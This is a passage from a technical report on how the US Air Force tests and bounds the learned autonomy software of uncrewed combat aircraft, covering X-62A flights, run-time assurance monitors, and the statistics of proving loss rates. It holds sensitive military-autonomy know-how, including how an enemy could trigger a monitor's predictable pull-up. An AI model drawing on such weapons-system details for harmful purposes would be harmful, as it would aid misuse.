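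The software also had an easier job in these dogfights than it would in combat, because it never had to find its enemy. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, an Air Force test pilot's account of a simpler training simulator, Gregory Search (2025) notes that the X-62A's software received the opponent's position and movement directly. Those data take fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits of data every second, some of it wrong. A radar can misjudge range, an infrared camera can lose its target against the sky, and a warning receiver can report a threat that is not there.

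Later work has started to fill this gap. In April 2026 the X-62A flew with an infrared sensor that fed live data to the software, which steered the aircraft towards an airborne target. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, but this does not give a success rate without the number of attempts. A radar is due next. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that put another company's software on the X-62A. The Air Force also plans to use F-16s with ordinary combat equipment as test aircraft, under a programme called VENOM. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing* presents VENOM as a complement to the X-62A.

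Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to test software that evades missiles. Test Pilot School students flew the aircraft through more than 100 test points after what the company described as billions of simulated missions. The company claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer", but The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) gives no figures comparing simulation with flight. Those figures would matter more than the number of missions, because a network trained to evade missiles could easily exploit a simulator's flaws. More usefully, the team tried out programs that check how closely the software's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Testers could use such a program to decide which simulated results to stop trusting.

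### The National Academies' study and what followed

Around the time of the dogfights, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reviewed, at the Air Force's request, how the service tested artificial intelligence. The committee found that testing relied largely on methods that teams had devised for individual projects and could not easily scale up. It wanted the Air Force to put a senior official in charge, train specialists and build the virtual environments needed for testing.

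The committee considered the basic principles of systems engineering just as valid for artificial intelligence. But it saw no clear line between developmental and operational testing for software that changes throughout its life, and it called for testing and monitoring to continue in service.

Some of this has since improved. The 2024 manual gives testers formal rules for accrediting simulations, though it covers weapons in general and not just learned software. The X-62A now has sensors and can take software from several suppliers. But two of the study's main concerns, virtual environments and skilled people, were still unresolved in March 2026, about two and a half years after the study. The operational test office was still asking the Pentagon to invest in a credible "synthetic range" for autonomous systems, with software and hardware in the loop. It also wanted stand-in uncrewed aircraft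 that ranges could keep up to date and share between programmes, and it planned to study the gaps in expertise left by recent staff cuts.

### What carries over from a stand-in aircraft

Some stand-ins are much simpler than the X-62A. In February 2026, General Atomics announced that its MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone, had flown with an F-22 and taken commands from the fighter's pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. That was about eight months before an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. So the Air Force could work on the pilot's controls and the data link without waiting for the new aircraft.

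The US Navy tested Shield AI's software on two BQM-177As, small jets normally used as targets for missile crews. Chomsky, in *U.S. Navy advances collaborative combat aircraft with AI-enabled autonomous manned-unmanned flight test*, reports that they flew off California on 11 December. A virtual F/A-18 ordered them to defend designated patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemies tried to enter. An earlier flight in August had tested the basic control laws, and the whole effort took 16 months. The wind, engines and delays were real, so the test could reveal errors such as a badly timed turn, but because the enemies were simulated, it could not reveal a failure to detect a real one.

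This applies more to some parts of a CCA system than to others. The table is an inference from how the two layers of software work.

| What testers examine | What carries over from the stand-in | What they need to repeat on the CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between software and aircraft | Most of it, if both follow the same interface standard | Messages that only the new aircraft uses |
| Pilot's orders and display | Most of it | Delays on the new data link |
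| Response time | Most of it, if the computer is the same | Everything, if it is different |
| Choice of tactics | Some, if speed, turning and range are similar | Tactics near the limits of either aircraft |
| Formation spacing and fuel planning | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Use of sensors | Little, unless the sensors are the same | Detection, false alarms and blind spots |

The flight autonomy makes a large difference to how well mission software transfers between aircraft. *BVR Sim* (2026) describes a network that learned long-range combat in a simulated F-16 and then flew four other simulated aircraft without retraining. When each aircraft had a low-level controller tuned for it, the network won 45.5% of its engagements on average. When they all used the F-16's controller settings, it won 13.2%. The low-level controller does roughly the job of flight autonomy, so the result suggests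 that tactics can carry over to another aircraft if the flight autonomy is tuned for it. This was one simulated experiment against a single opponent that followed fixed rules, so the percentages will not apply to a CCA.

The X-62A had a similar advantage because its learned software worked the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would, and the F-16's own flight control system moved the control surfaces. The interceptor with the runaway clock had no such layer, so its network had to learn the low-level behaviour of one particular aircraft.

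Officers who work with CCA expect the differences to matter. Colonel Helfrich disclosed in February 2026 that the YFQ-44A had flown with two mission autonomy systems. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, said of the software and aircraft that "they're not equal" and that his unit would have to learn the strengths of each. With three software companies in the current competition and two aircraft, there are six possible pairings. Once the Air Force picks a main supplier, it can concentrate on that supplier's two pairings, but a good record on the FQ-42A will still not be enough to clear the same software for the FQ-44A.

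## Limiting in flight what the software can do

Simulation and stand-in flights can test only a sample of what the mission software might do, so some faults will reach the real aircraft. Run-time assurance limits the harm these faults can cause by having a monitor hand control to a simpler backup program before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. On a CCA, the flight autonomy does part of this job.

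### From a proposed command to a recovery

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions of the method. In one of the simplest, this sequence repeats many times a second:

1. The complex software proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates a recovery manoeuvre that engineers chose and tested in advance, such as rolling level and pulling up.
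4. If the simulated recovery stays within every limit, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If it breaks a limit, the backup program takes over and flies the recovery.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of danger, the complex software gets control back.

The monitor has to simulate a recovery because an aircraft can be within all its limits and still be unable to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. They call the states from which recovery is still possible the "safe set". A state is in the set if the recovery manoeuvre, started from that state, would keep the aircraft within its limits throughout and end in a condition the aircraft can hold, such as a level circle.

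The monitor accepts a command only if it predicts that the aircraft will still be in the safe set afterwards. A recovery is therefore available at the next check, however bad the next command is. This is how the method can contain software that nobody fully understands, but it works only while the monitor's predictions are right.

### The parts of the system

The main published standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, an American standards organisation, wrote it with the civil approval of uncrewed aircraft in mind, but the same parts would suit a CCA. The last column of the table applies them to a minimum height.

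| Part | Job | For a minimum height |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally supplies the commands, but has not gone through the usual aviation checks | The mission autonomy |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other parts use it | Compares the heights from two instruments |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is heading out of its limits and selects a response | Predicts the lowest point of a pull-up |
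| Switch | Lets exactly one source of commands through | Changes from the mission autonomy to the recovery |
| Recovery function | Supplies commands that keep the aircraft within its limits | Rolls level and pulls up |

Engineers have to verify every part except the complex function, as thoroughly as a safety assessment requires. They also set two boundaries. The system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one, and recovery begins when it reaches the inner one. If the complex function keeps issuing dangerous commands, the aircraft can stay between the two boundaries, safe but under the backup's control. Engineers also have to prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth between the complex function and the backup, a problem ASTM calls "chattering".

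The protection applies only where both the monitor and the recovery work. For example, if the pull-up needs at least 250 knots, the backup cannot recover the aircraft below that speed, even though the monitor still detects the danger. The standard requires engineers to work out the conditions in which both work and to use the system only in those conditions.

### A worked example with an altitude floor

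The numbers here are invented. An aircraft is descending at *v* metres per second towards a floor that it must not cross. The system takes *t* seconds to react, and the aircraft falls *v·t* metres in that time. The pull-up then slows the descent at *a* metres per second squared. That takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v/2*, so the aircraft falls a further *v²/(2a)* metres:

*height needed = v·t + v²/(2a)*

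At 150 metres per second, with a half-second delay and a net upward acceleration of 4 g, the aircraft descends 75 metres during the delay and 287 metres during the pull-up. The monitor therefore starts the recovery about 362 metres above the floor.

At the weight set in the monitor, the wing can produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight, which leaves 4 g to stop the descent after subtracting gravity. If the aircraft is actually 25% heavier, the same lift is only four times its weight and leaves 3 g. The aircraft then needs about 457 metres to stop descending but has only 362, so it goes 95 metres below the floor. If the floor is the ground, the aircraft hits it while descending at 75 metres per second, half its original rate.

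| Rate of descent | Height needed at 4 g | Height needed at 3 g |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 57 m | 67 m |
| 100 m/s | 177 m | 220 m |
| 150 m/s | 362 m | 457 m |
| 200 m/s | 610 m | 780 m |

The error grows with the square of the rate of descent, from about 10 metres at 50 metres per second to 170 metres at 200 metres per second. A test team that tried only gentle descents could find that a 50-metre buffer worked every time, and still lose the aircraft in a steep dive.

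The YFQ-42A crashed because its autopilot had the wrong figure for weight and balance. The same error could make a monitor fail if it gets the aircraft's weight from the autopilot, so the monitor needs its own estimate, perhaps from how hard the aircraft accelerates for a given amount of lift. Engineers can also have the monitor calculate the recovery for the heaviest plausible aircraft, but it will then take over earlier than necessary when the aircraft is lighter.

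### The record on crewed fighters

The best evidence that such a monitor can work in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), introduced on the F-16 in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. His jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

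Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Both counts are undated, so the total may now be higher. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) says it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft.

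A dozen saves are good evidence that the system works, because most of those jets would otherwise have hit the ground. But the count leaves out the times the system failed to act or acted for no reason. The system also protects trained pilots, who seldom fly at the ground. New mission software might fly at the ground more often, or in ways that no pilot would.

### The X-62A and later research

The X-62A, the F-16 that flew DARPA's dogfighting software, has a "safety trip" that disconnects the experimental software when the aircraft approaches a monitored limit, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", then slowly improve. Engineers had proven this system in the late 1990s and did not change it for the artificial intelligence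 flights. Gray said the school could therefore rate each of those flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

A CCA has no safety pilot to take over, so its backup program has to do more than steady the aircraft. It may need to keep the aircraft flying until an operator responds, or bring it home if nobody does.

More recent work tries to intervene less abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on the X-62A that mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

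*command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command*

The backup's share of control, λ, depends on the smallest safety margin in a simulated recovery, here a level turn through 180 degrees. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. As the margin grows, λ falls exponentially towards 0 and control passes to the pilot. If engineers set the formula so that the pilot has half the control at a margin of 100 metres, the pilot has three-quarters at 200 metres and about 97% at 500 metres.

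Over five flights in September 2024, the monitor completed 14 test points, in many of which a pilot tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft above a floor of 18,700 feet and inside a boundary on the map, even when the pilot kept rolling towards that boundary. The testers sensibly set the floor high enough that a failure would have done no harm.

In the tests, the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model assumed. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored the wind. Near the height limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed towards the limit and the backup pushed away. The monitor also began to act rather far from the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed quickly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on how high the nose can point. These problems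 were all small, but exceeding the g limit could matter a good deal on an aircraft carrying more weight than its model allows for.

These flights tested a human pilot's commands, and there is less evidence for learned software. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related monitor steered a simulated X-62A, flown by a neural network, away from another aircraft. Kohler reports that in April 2026 the real X-62A tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but gives no results. NASA has also flown software of this kind, which according to Ancel (2024) detected and assessed hazards and, in later tests, commanded manoeuvres to avoid them.

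### Taking over when nobody needs it

A monitor that acts too early can ruin an attack or break up a formation. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

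To decide how early the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground, and counted any earlier action by the system as a nuisance.

Safety buffers use up this allowance quickly. In the altitude example, a 95-metre buffer for a wrong weight takes up about 0.6 seconds at 150 metres per second. Adding 75 metres in case the controls respond half a second late and 50 metres for errors in the terrain map would bring the total to about 1.5 seconds. Engineers who want more protection than that have to measure the aircraft better or accept some unnecessary take-overs.

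Combat makes the choice harder. In the X-62A's closest dogfight passes, the two aircraft may have been little more than a second apart, so a monitor that acted whenever another aircraft was within two seconds would probably have spoiled them. An enemy who learned when a CCA's monitor takes over could also force the aircraft down until the monitor flew a predictable pull-up.

A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour, so even a very low error rate causes repeated false alarms. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the monitor will take over needlessly about once every 14 hours. With five such monitors, a needless takeover happens about every three hours.

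F-16 pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, or switch Auto GCAS off. For a CCA, somebody has to decide who can switch off a similar system. A pilot in another aircraft may not notice that it is off, and the system protects against very little if the mission software it monitors can switch it off.

### Conflicting monitors and bad data

An aircraft usually has several limits, and recovering from one danger can lead to another. Suppose a CCA is diving near the edge of its test range, with a crewed fighter above it. The ground monitor commands a pull-up, the boundary monitor commands a hard turn, and the collision monitor commands the aircraft to stay low. Five monitors can produce 26 combinations of two or more simultaneous alarms, and engineers need to know what the aircraft will do in each.

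ASTM requires an "arbitrator" to choose between the responses, for example by picking the one with the least risk. The usual approach is to deal with the most urgent danger first. This lets engineers verify each monitor separately, but the aircraft may avoid hitting the ground and then fly out of the range. That might be acceptable over desert, but not if the range borders a town.

The alternative is a single system that looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies all the limits. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have combined Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft, which chooses among nine manoeuvres, whereas the F-16's ground system has only one. The combined system can find better escapes, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such integration greatly increases cost and takes much longer. Integration also makes the trusted part of the software bigger, which weakens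 the main reason for trusting it.

Faulty sensors are a separate problem. If the navigation system indicates that the aircraft is upside down when it is upright, a monitor could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The input manager can catch some of these errors by comparing instruments. If one indicates 500 metres above the ground and another 1,000, at least one is wrong, even if each reading is plausible alone. The comparison does not show which, but a third instrument or the aircraft's recent movements may help.

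Auto GCAS does not act if a system it depends on has failed. That is reasonable when a pilot is aboard and can keep flying by other means. An uncrewed aircraft with the same rule would continue under the complex software alone, and a broken sensor might be misleading that software too.

### Tactics have no simple safe state

All these monitors depend on a safe state that engineers can define, such as level flight above a minimum altitude, but tactical decisions rarely have one. Suppose two hostile jets approach the fighter that a CCA is supposed to protect. Turning for home may save the CCA but leave the pilot exposed, circling makes it an easy target, and attacking may lose it for no gain. The best choice depends on the enemy's missiles and the pilot's plan, and a monitor that could identify it would be about as complicated as the software it was checking.

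Engineers can still monitor parts of a plan. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested monitors, one each for the aircraft's stability, its guidance, its route and the tasks that the mission planner assigns. On a CCA, the upper monitors could reject a route that leaves the assigned area or uses fuel the aircraft needs to get home. They would not stop an unwise order that broke no rule.

The choice of target is harder to check, because the monitor would have to determine whether the aircraft on the radar is hostile, which is the same problem the software is trying to solve. If both use the same radar, they will often make the same mistake. Requiring a human to approve each weapon release partly addresses this problem. Holding fire by default is easy to program and protects bystanders, but it can get the pilot of a crewed fighter killed.

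### Does a monitor justify less testing?

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that its architecture prevents any remaining surprises in learned software from affecting safety. Collins now supplies mission autonomy for CCA, so it has a commercial interest in this being true, but the reasoning is sound within limits. Once engineers have verified the monitor and the backup, they do not have to repeat that work when the complex software changes, because the protection does not depend on how that software works. ASTM lists lower cost and a shorter schedule among the benefits, since a company can revise the complex software quickly, even after certification. The X-62A team, for example, changed its software between flights without changing the safety trips.

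ASTM also says designers should not use a monitor as a substitute for good design, and Hobbs and colleagues say some confidence in the software itself is still necessary. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a hypothetical flight in which an aircraft controlled by a neural network joins a formation. Monitors were meant to keep the aircraft from colliding or leaving its area, but the plan still called for a safety pilot and for simulating every scenario first.

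The software's own quality still matters even with a monitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor fails to save the aircraft once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the software runs into a limit once in 100 flights, the Air Force will lose an aircraft about every 100,000 flights. If it runs into limits ten times per flight, the Air Force will lose one about every 100 flights with the same monitor. The real loss rate could be higher if one broken sensor gives false readings to both the software and the monitor.

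A verified monitor justifies flying immature software earlier, especially over an empty range. It can also replace much of the testing meant to prove that the software will never exceed a particular limit. It does not justify fewer tests of tactics, or of how often the software reaches its limits. A change to the aircraft, such as a heavier weapon, requires checking the monitor again, even if the mission software is unchanged.

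Testers can count take-overs in simulation and in flight to find out how often the software needs the monitor. To find out how often the monitor fails, they have to deliberately create situations in which it should take over, as the X-62A's pilot did, because with good software it may act too rarely for its faults to show. Even then, 14 successful test points are far too few to establish a failure rate of one in 1,000.

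## Calculating what a number of flights proves

The X-62A's monitor passed all 14 of its test points. A monitor that failed one time in five would still pass all 14 about 4% of the time, so the result rules out only a very bad monitor. The same reasoning applies to aircraft losses, and readers can use it to judge a claim based on a number of successful flights.

### Clean flights

Suppose every flight has the same chance, *p*, of ending in the loss of the aircraft. The chance that one flight goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* flights in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the loss rate at which so good a record would have only a 5% chance:

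*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 43 flights without a loss, the limit is about 6.7% per flight, or one loss in 15 flights.

The limit means that if the true rate were 6.7% or higher, a record this clean would occur at most one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 6.7%. A probability for the rate itself requires some belief about the aircraft held before it flew. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, warns that the two kinds of "confidence" have "radically different meanings", although people make decisions with both.

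To show a loss rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 flights without a loss. Six prototypes flying three times a week each would take more than three years to complete them, which is longer than the whole test schedule. An aircraft with a true loss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would still have only a 22% chance of passing.

### After a loss

With one loss in 43 flights, the best single estimate is 1/43, or 2.3%. For the upper limit, we look for the rate at which 43 flights would produce no more than one loss only 5% of the time:

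*(1 − p)^43 + 43p(1 − p)^42 = 0.05*

This gives about 10.6%. At the other end, an aircraft with a loss rate of 0.12%, or 1 in 840, would have a 5% chance of at least one loss in 43 flights. So the record is consistent with a loss every ten flights and, just barely, with one every 800.

| Flights | 95% upper limit with no losses | 95% upper limit with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% | 10.6% |
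| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The number 43 is the rough total of YFQ-42A flights that David Alexander of General Atomics gave Trimble in an interview. He gave no breakdown by aircraft or software version, so these results are illustrations, not estimates for that aircraft. Some flights probably tested the faulty version and others the corrected one. If 30 came before the correction and 13 after, the corrected version had 13 clean flights, and its upper limit was about 21%.

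### How a fast programme breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that the flights are independent, that the software stays the same and that the flights resemble those in service.

Flights are not independent if they repeat the same conditions. A team might make 40 flights over eight days, with the same fuel load, weather and manoeuvres on all five flights of each day. In the worst case, all five flights on a given day have the same result, so the team has effectively run only eight tests, and the upper limit is 31% instead of 7%.

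*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, surprisingly, some failures can allow confidence in a low failure rate to grow towards certainty in its example of self-driving cars. This is probably because a long run of successes might be one easy test repeated many times, while an isolated failure among successes shows that the tests differ.

The software seldom stays the same for long. General Atomics built and flew several YFQ-42As and put Collins's mission software on the type in less than six months, according to its *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. A total of all the flights therefore combines several aircraft and at least two software configurations.

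Early flights also differ from those in service. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that CCAs first flew in formation with each other in November 2026, under Shield AI's software. Flights before then, no matter how many, provide no direct evidence about how often two CCAs would collide.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a failure rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. A drone that stays up for 13 hours adds 13 hours to the record but only one take-off and one landing.

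### Reliability-growth models

Engineers repair faults as they find them, so the latest version should fail less often than earlier ones. A reliability-growth model estimates the improvement by fitting a trend to the gaps between failures. A programme has too few crashes to fit a trend, so it would have to use lesser failures, such as flights in which the safety monitor took over.

For example, the monitor might take over after 4 flights, then after 9 more, 20 more and 45 more, and the team might make a repair each time. Each gap is about 2.25 times as long as the one before, so the model predicts about 100 flights until the next takeover. The team has that estimate after 78 flights, but it would need about 300 flights without a takeover to show directly that the takeover rate is below 1 in 100.

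Reliability usually improves more slowly as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and each repair helps less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

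These models are most misleading when a repair adds a new fault, because most of them assume that repairs work or average out the setbacks. Littlewood and Strigini argue that for safety-critical software the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. The models are especially doubtful for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the fault.

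A change in the flights can also cause the trend. Even with the same software, takeovers will become less frequent if the crew moves to gentler manoeuvres and more frequent if it moves to harder ones.

### Using earlier evidence

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible loss rate was before the flights, and updates it with the results. If a team's prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 43 flights without a loss give a 95% probability that the rate is below 6.6%, almost the same as the earlier limit.

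The reduction in required flights comes from a better prior. If the autopilot has also made 500 clean flights on a stand-in aircraft, and engineers judge each equivalent to a fifth of a flight on the real one, that adds 100 flights to the 43, and the limit falls to about 2.1%.

The result then depends on that fraction, which people can easily set too high. General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties. If none had ended in an autopilot failure, and each counted as a hundredth of a flight on the new autopilot, they would equal 7,000 clean flights and give an upper limit of about 1 in 2,350. At that rate, an aircraft would have less than a 2% chance of crashing within 43 flights. The YFQ-42A's crash suggests that even a hundredth was too high.

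A company's reputation is also weaker evidence than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful projects, there is still about an 8% chance that the next one falls short.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* describes a more cautious approach that doesn't require a complete prior. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits the statement. In this example, 1,000 flights without a failure would give at least 92% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 500. They would not raise the original 80% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, because in the most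 pessimistic case the true rate is either just below or just above that figure, and 1,000 flights without a failure are about equally likely either way.

### Simulating rare failures more often

The third way to reduce the number of flights needed is importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then correcting the results for the difference in frequency.

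Say that a strong gust coincides with a lost data link on one flight in 10,000, and that the software loses the aircraft in 20% of those cases. The true loss rate is 1 in 50,000. In ordinary random simulation, testers would need five million runs to see about 100 losses. Instead, they can put the dangerous combination into half of 1,000 runs. They see about 100 losses in the 500 dangerous runs. Each has to count for much less than one, because the combination appears 5,000 times as often in the simulation as in reality:

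*100 losses ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000 runs = 1 in 50,000*

This estimate is accurate only if the one-in-10,000 figure is right. If the combination occurs on one flight in 1,000 instead, the loss rate is ten times higher. Testers also learn very little from this method about conditions they did not think to emphasise. The other 500 runs in this example were ordinary flights without a loss, so the formula above gives an upper limit of about 0.6% for the loss rate on such flights, which is 300 times the estimate. Presenting the simulation's result as the loss rate of the whole aircraft would be a mistake, because it measured only one known danger well.

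More simulated runs cannot correct a faulty simulator. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits a fault that destroys one aircraft in every 100 real flights, that chance alone adds 1 in 2,000 to the expected loss rate per flight, even after a billion clean runs.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The best-known results concern civil aviation, where the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems that could fail.

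In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. One copy of the system would run for over a million years, on average, before failing once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

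They then looked at ways around the problem:

- Running tests faster than real time works for a system that receives an input once a day, but a flight control system receives ten or more every second. Testers also have to work out whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.
- Growth models did not help enough. Extrapolating from data on six real programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to go would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.
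- Two separately written programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million, but only if their failures were independent. In experiments, the gain was much smaller. One reason is that inputs that are difficult for one team's program tend to be difficult for another's.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian analysis. If we start with no knowledge of a system and watch it run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for that long again without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, we would first need to watch a billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but someone who claims a million hours after testing for a thousand has to believe most of the claim before the test begins.

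### What researchers have proposed since

On a web page that Butler curated, NASA recommended formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software. It reasoned that if nobody can measure such a low failure rate, engineers should at least develop the software as rigorously as they can. Littlewood and Strigini had already objected that proofs can contain errors, and that they apply to a description of the product rather than to the product itself. For example, a proof that an autopilot is stable at a given weight doesn't show that it is stable if the aircraft weighs more.

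Faster computers have made it possible to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a fail is correct. They also deny ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. In their view, the basic message still held after 20 years.

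Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), written at Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on learned components in safety-related systems, still calls it infeasible to do this by test mileage alone.

A more promising answer is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that when an airliner enters service, people need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, not proof that the aircraft will be safe for its whole life. If those months are safe, that record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

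Suppose that design reviews and analysis make engineers 90% confident that a program's aircraft have no serious fault, and that the aircraft then complete 1,000 clean flights. On the most pessimistic assumptions about the other 10%, there is at least a 97% chance that the next 1,000 flights will all be clean, but only about a 93% chance for the next 10,000. The fleet should therefore grow in steps, with the number of flights planned for each step no more than a few times the number already completed.

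This suits some CCA software better than the rest. A small safety monitor might have no serious faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* says we cannot expect this of self-driving software, because it depends on imperfect machine learning, and the same seems true of learned mission autonomy.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) offers an approach for systems that will certainly have faults. The operator deploys the system once its expected safety is acceptable, even if the estimate is uncertain, and uses feedback from service to reduce the uncertainty quickly. This exposes the public to risk while the operator learns, which is easier to accept for uncrewed jets over a desert than for cars in a city. But peacetime flying would provide feedback mostly about accidents and very little about how the software behaves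 in a war.

### What loss rate is acceptable?

Officials often call CCAs "attritable", meaning that a commander can accept losing some of them, but at up to $30 million each they cost too much to lose carelessly. The Air Force wants 500 by 2032, and the table shows what different accident rates would cost if each aircraft flew 50 times a year.

| Accidental losses per flight | Aircraft lost a year | Annual cost at $30 million each | Chance that an aircraft survives 500 flights | Clean flights needed to show the rate |
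|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 250 | $7.5 billion | Under 1% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | $750 million | 61% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | $75 million | 95% | 30,000 |

A loss rate of 1 in 100 flights would destroy half the fleet in a year. Reducing the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would save $675 million a year, which would pay for a lot of testing. A further tenfold reduction would save less than $70 million a year and might not be worth the delay. On cost alone, a sensible peacetime target is probably around 1 in 10,000. No prototype programme can demonstrate that rate before production, but a fleet of 500 would fly 30,000 times in about 14 months.

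In war, accidents may account for only a small share of the aircraft lost. If the enemy shoots down one CCA in every 20 sorties, the force would lose 50 aircraft in 1,000 sorties, and an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 would add only one more. Holding the aircraft back for a year to prevent that one accident would make little sense if pilots needed it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones because the technology that protects a crew from the enemy also makes the system more complicated and more likely to fail.

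The argument applies only when the aircraft is the main loss. If a CCA hits the fighter beside it or crashes into a town, its low price is irrelevant. Such accidents need separate, much lower limits.

### A separate target for weapons

Wrongful weapon use, such as firing at a friendly aircraft or an airliner, also needs its own limit. If the Air Force combined it with accidental losses in one failure rate, that rate could fall because of 20 fewer crashes even though one more friendly pilot was shot down.

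The two targets can also conflict, since holding fire when unsure protects friendly aircraft but may mean losing more CCAs. Setting two targets means the government has to decide how to trade one against the other, and can do so openly, whereas a single target would leave that decision to the supplier.

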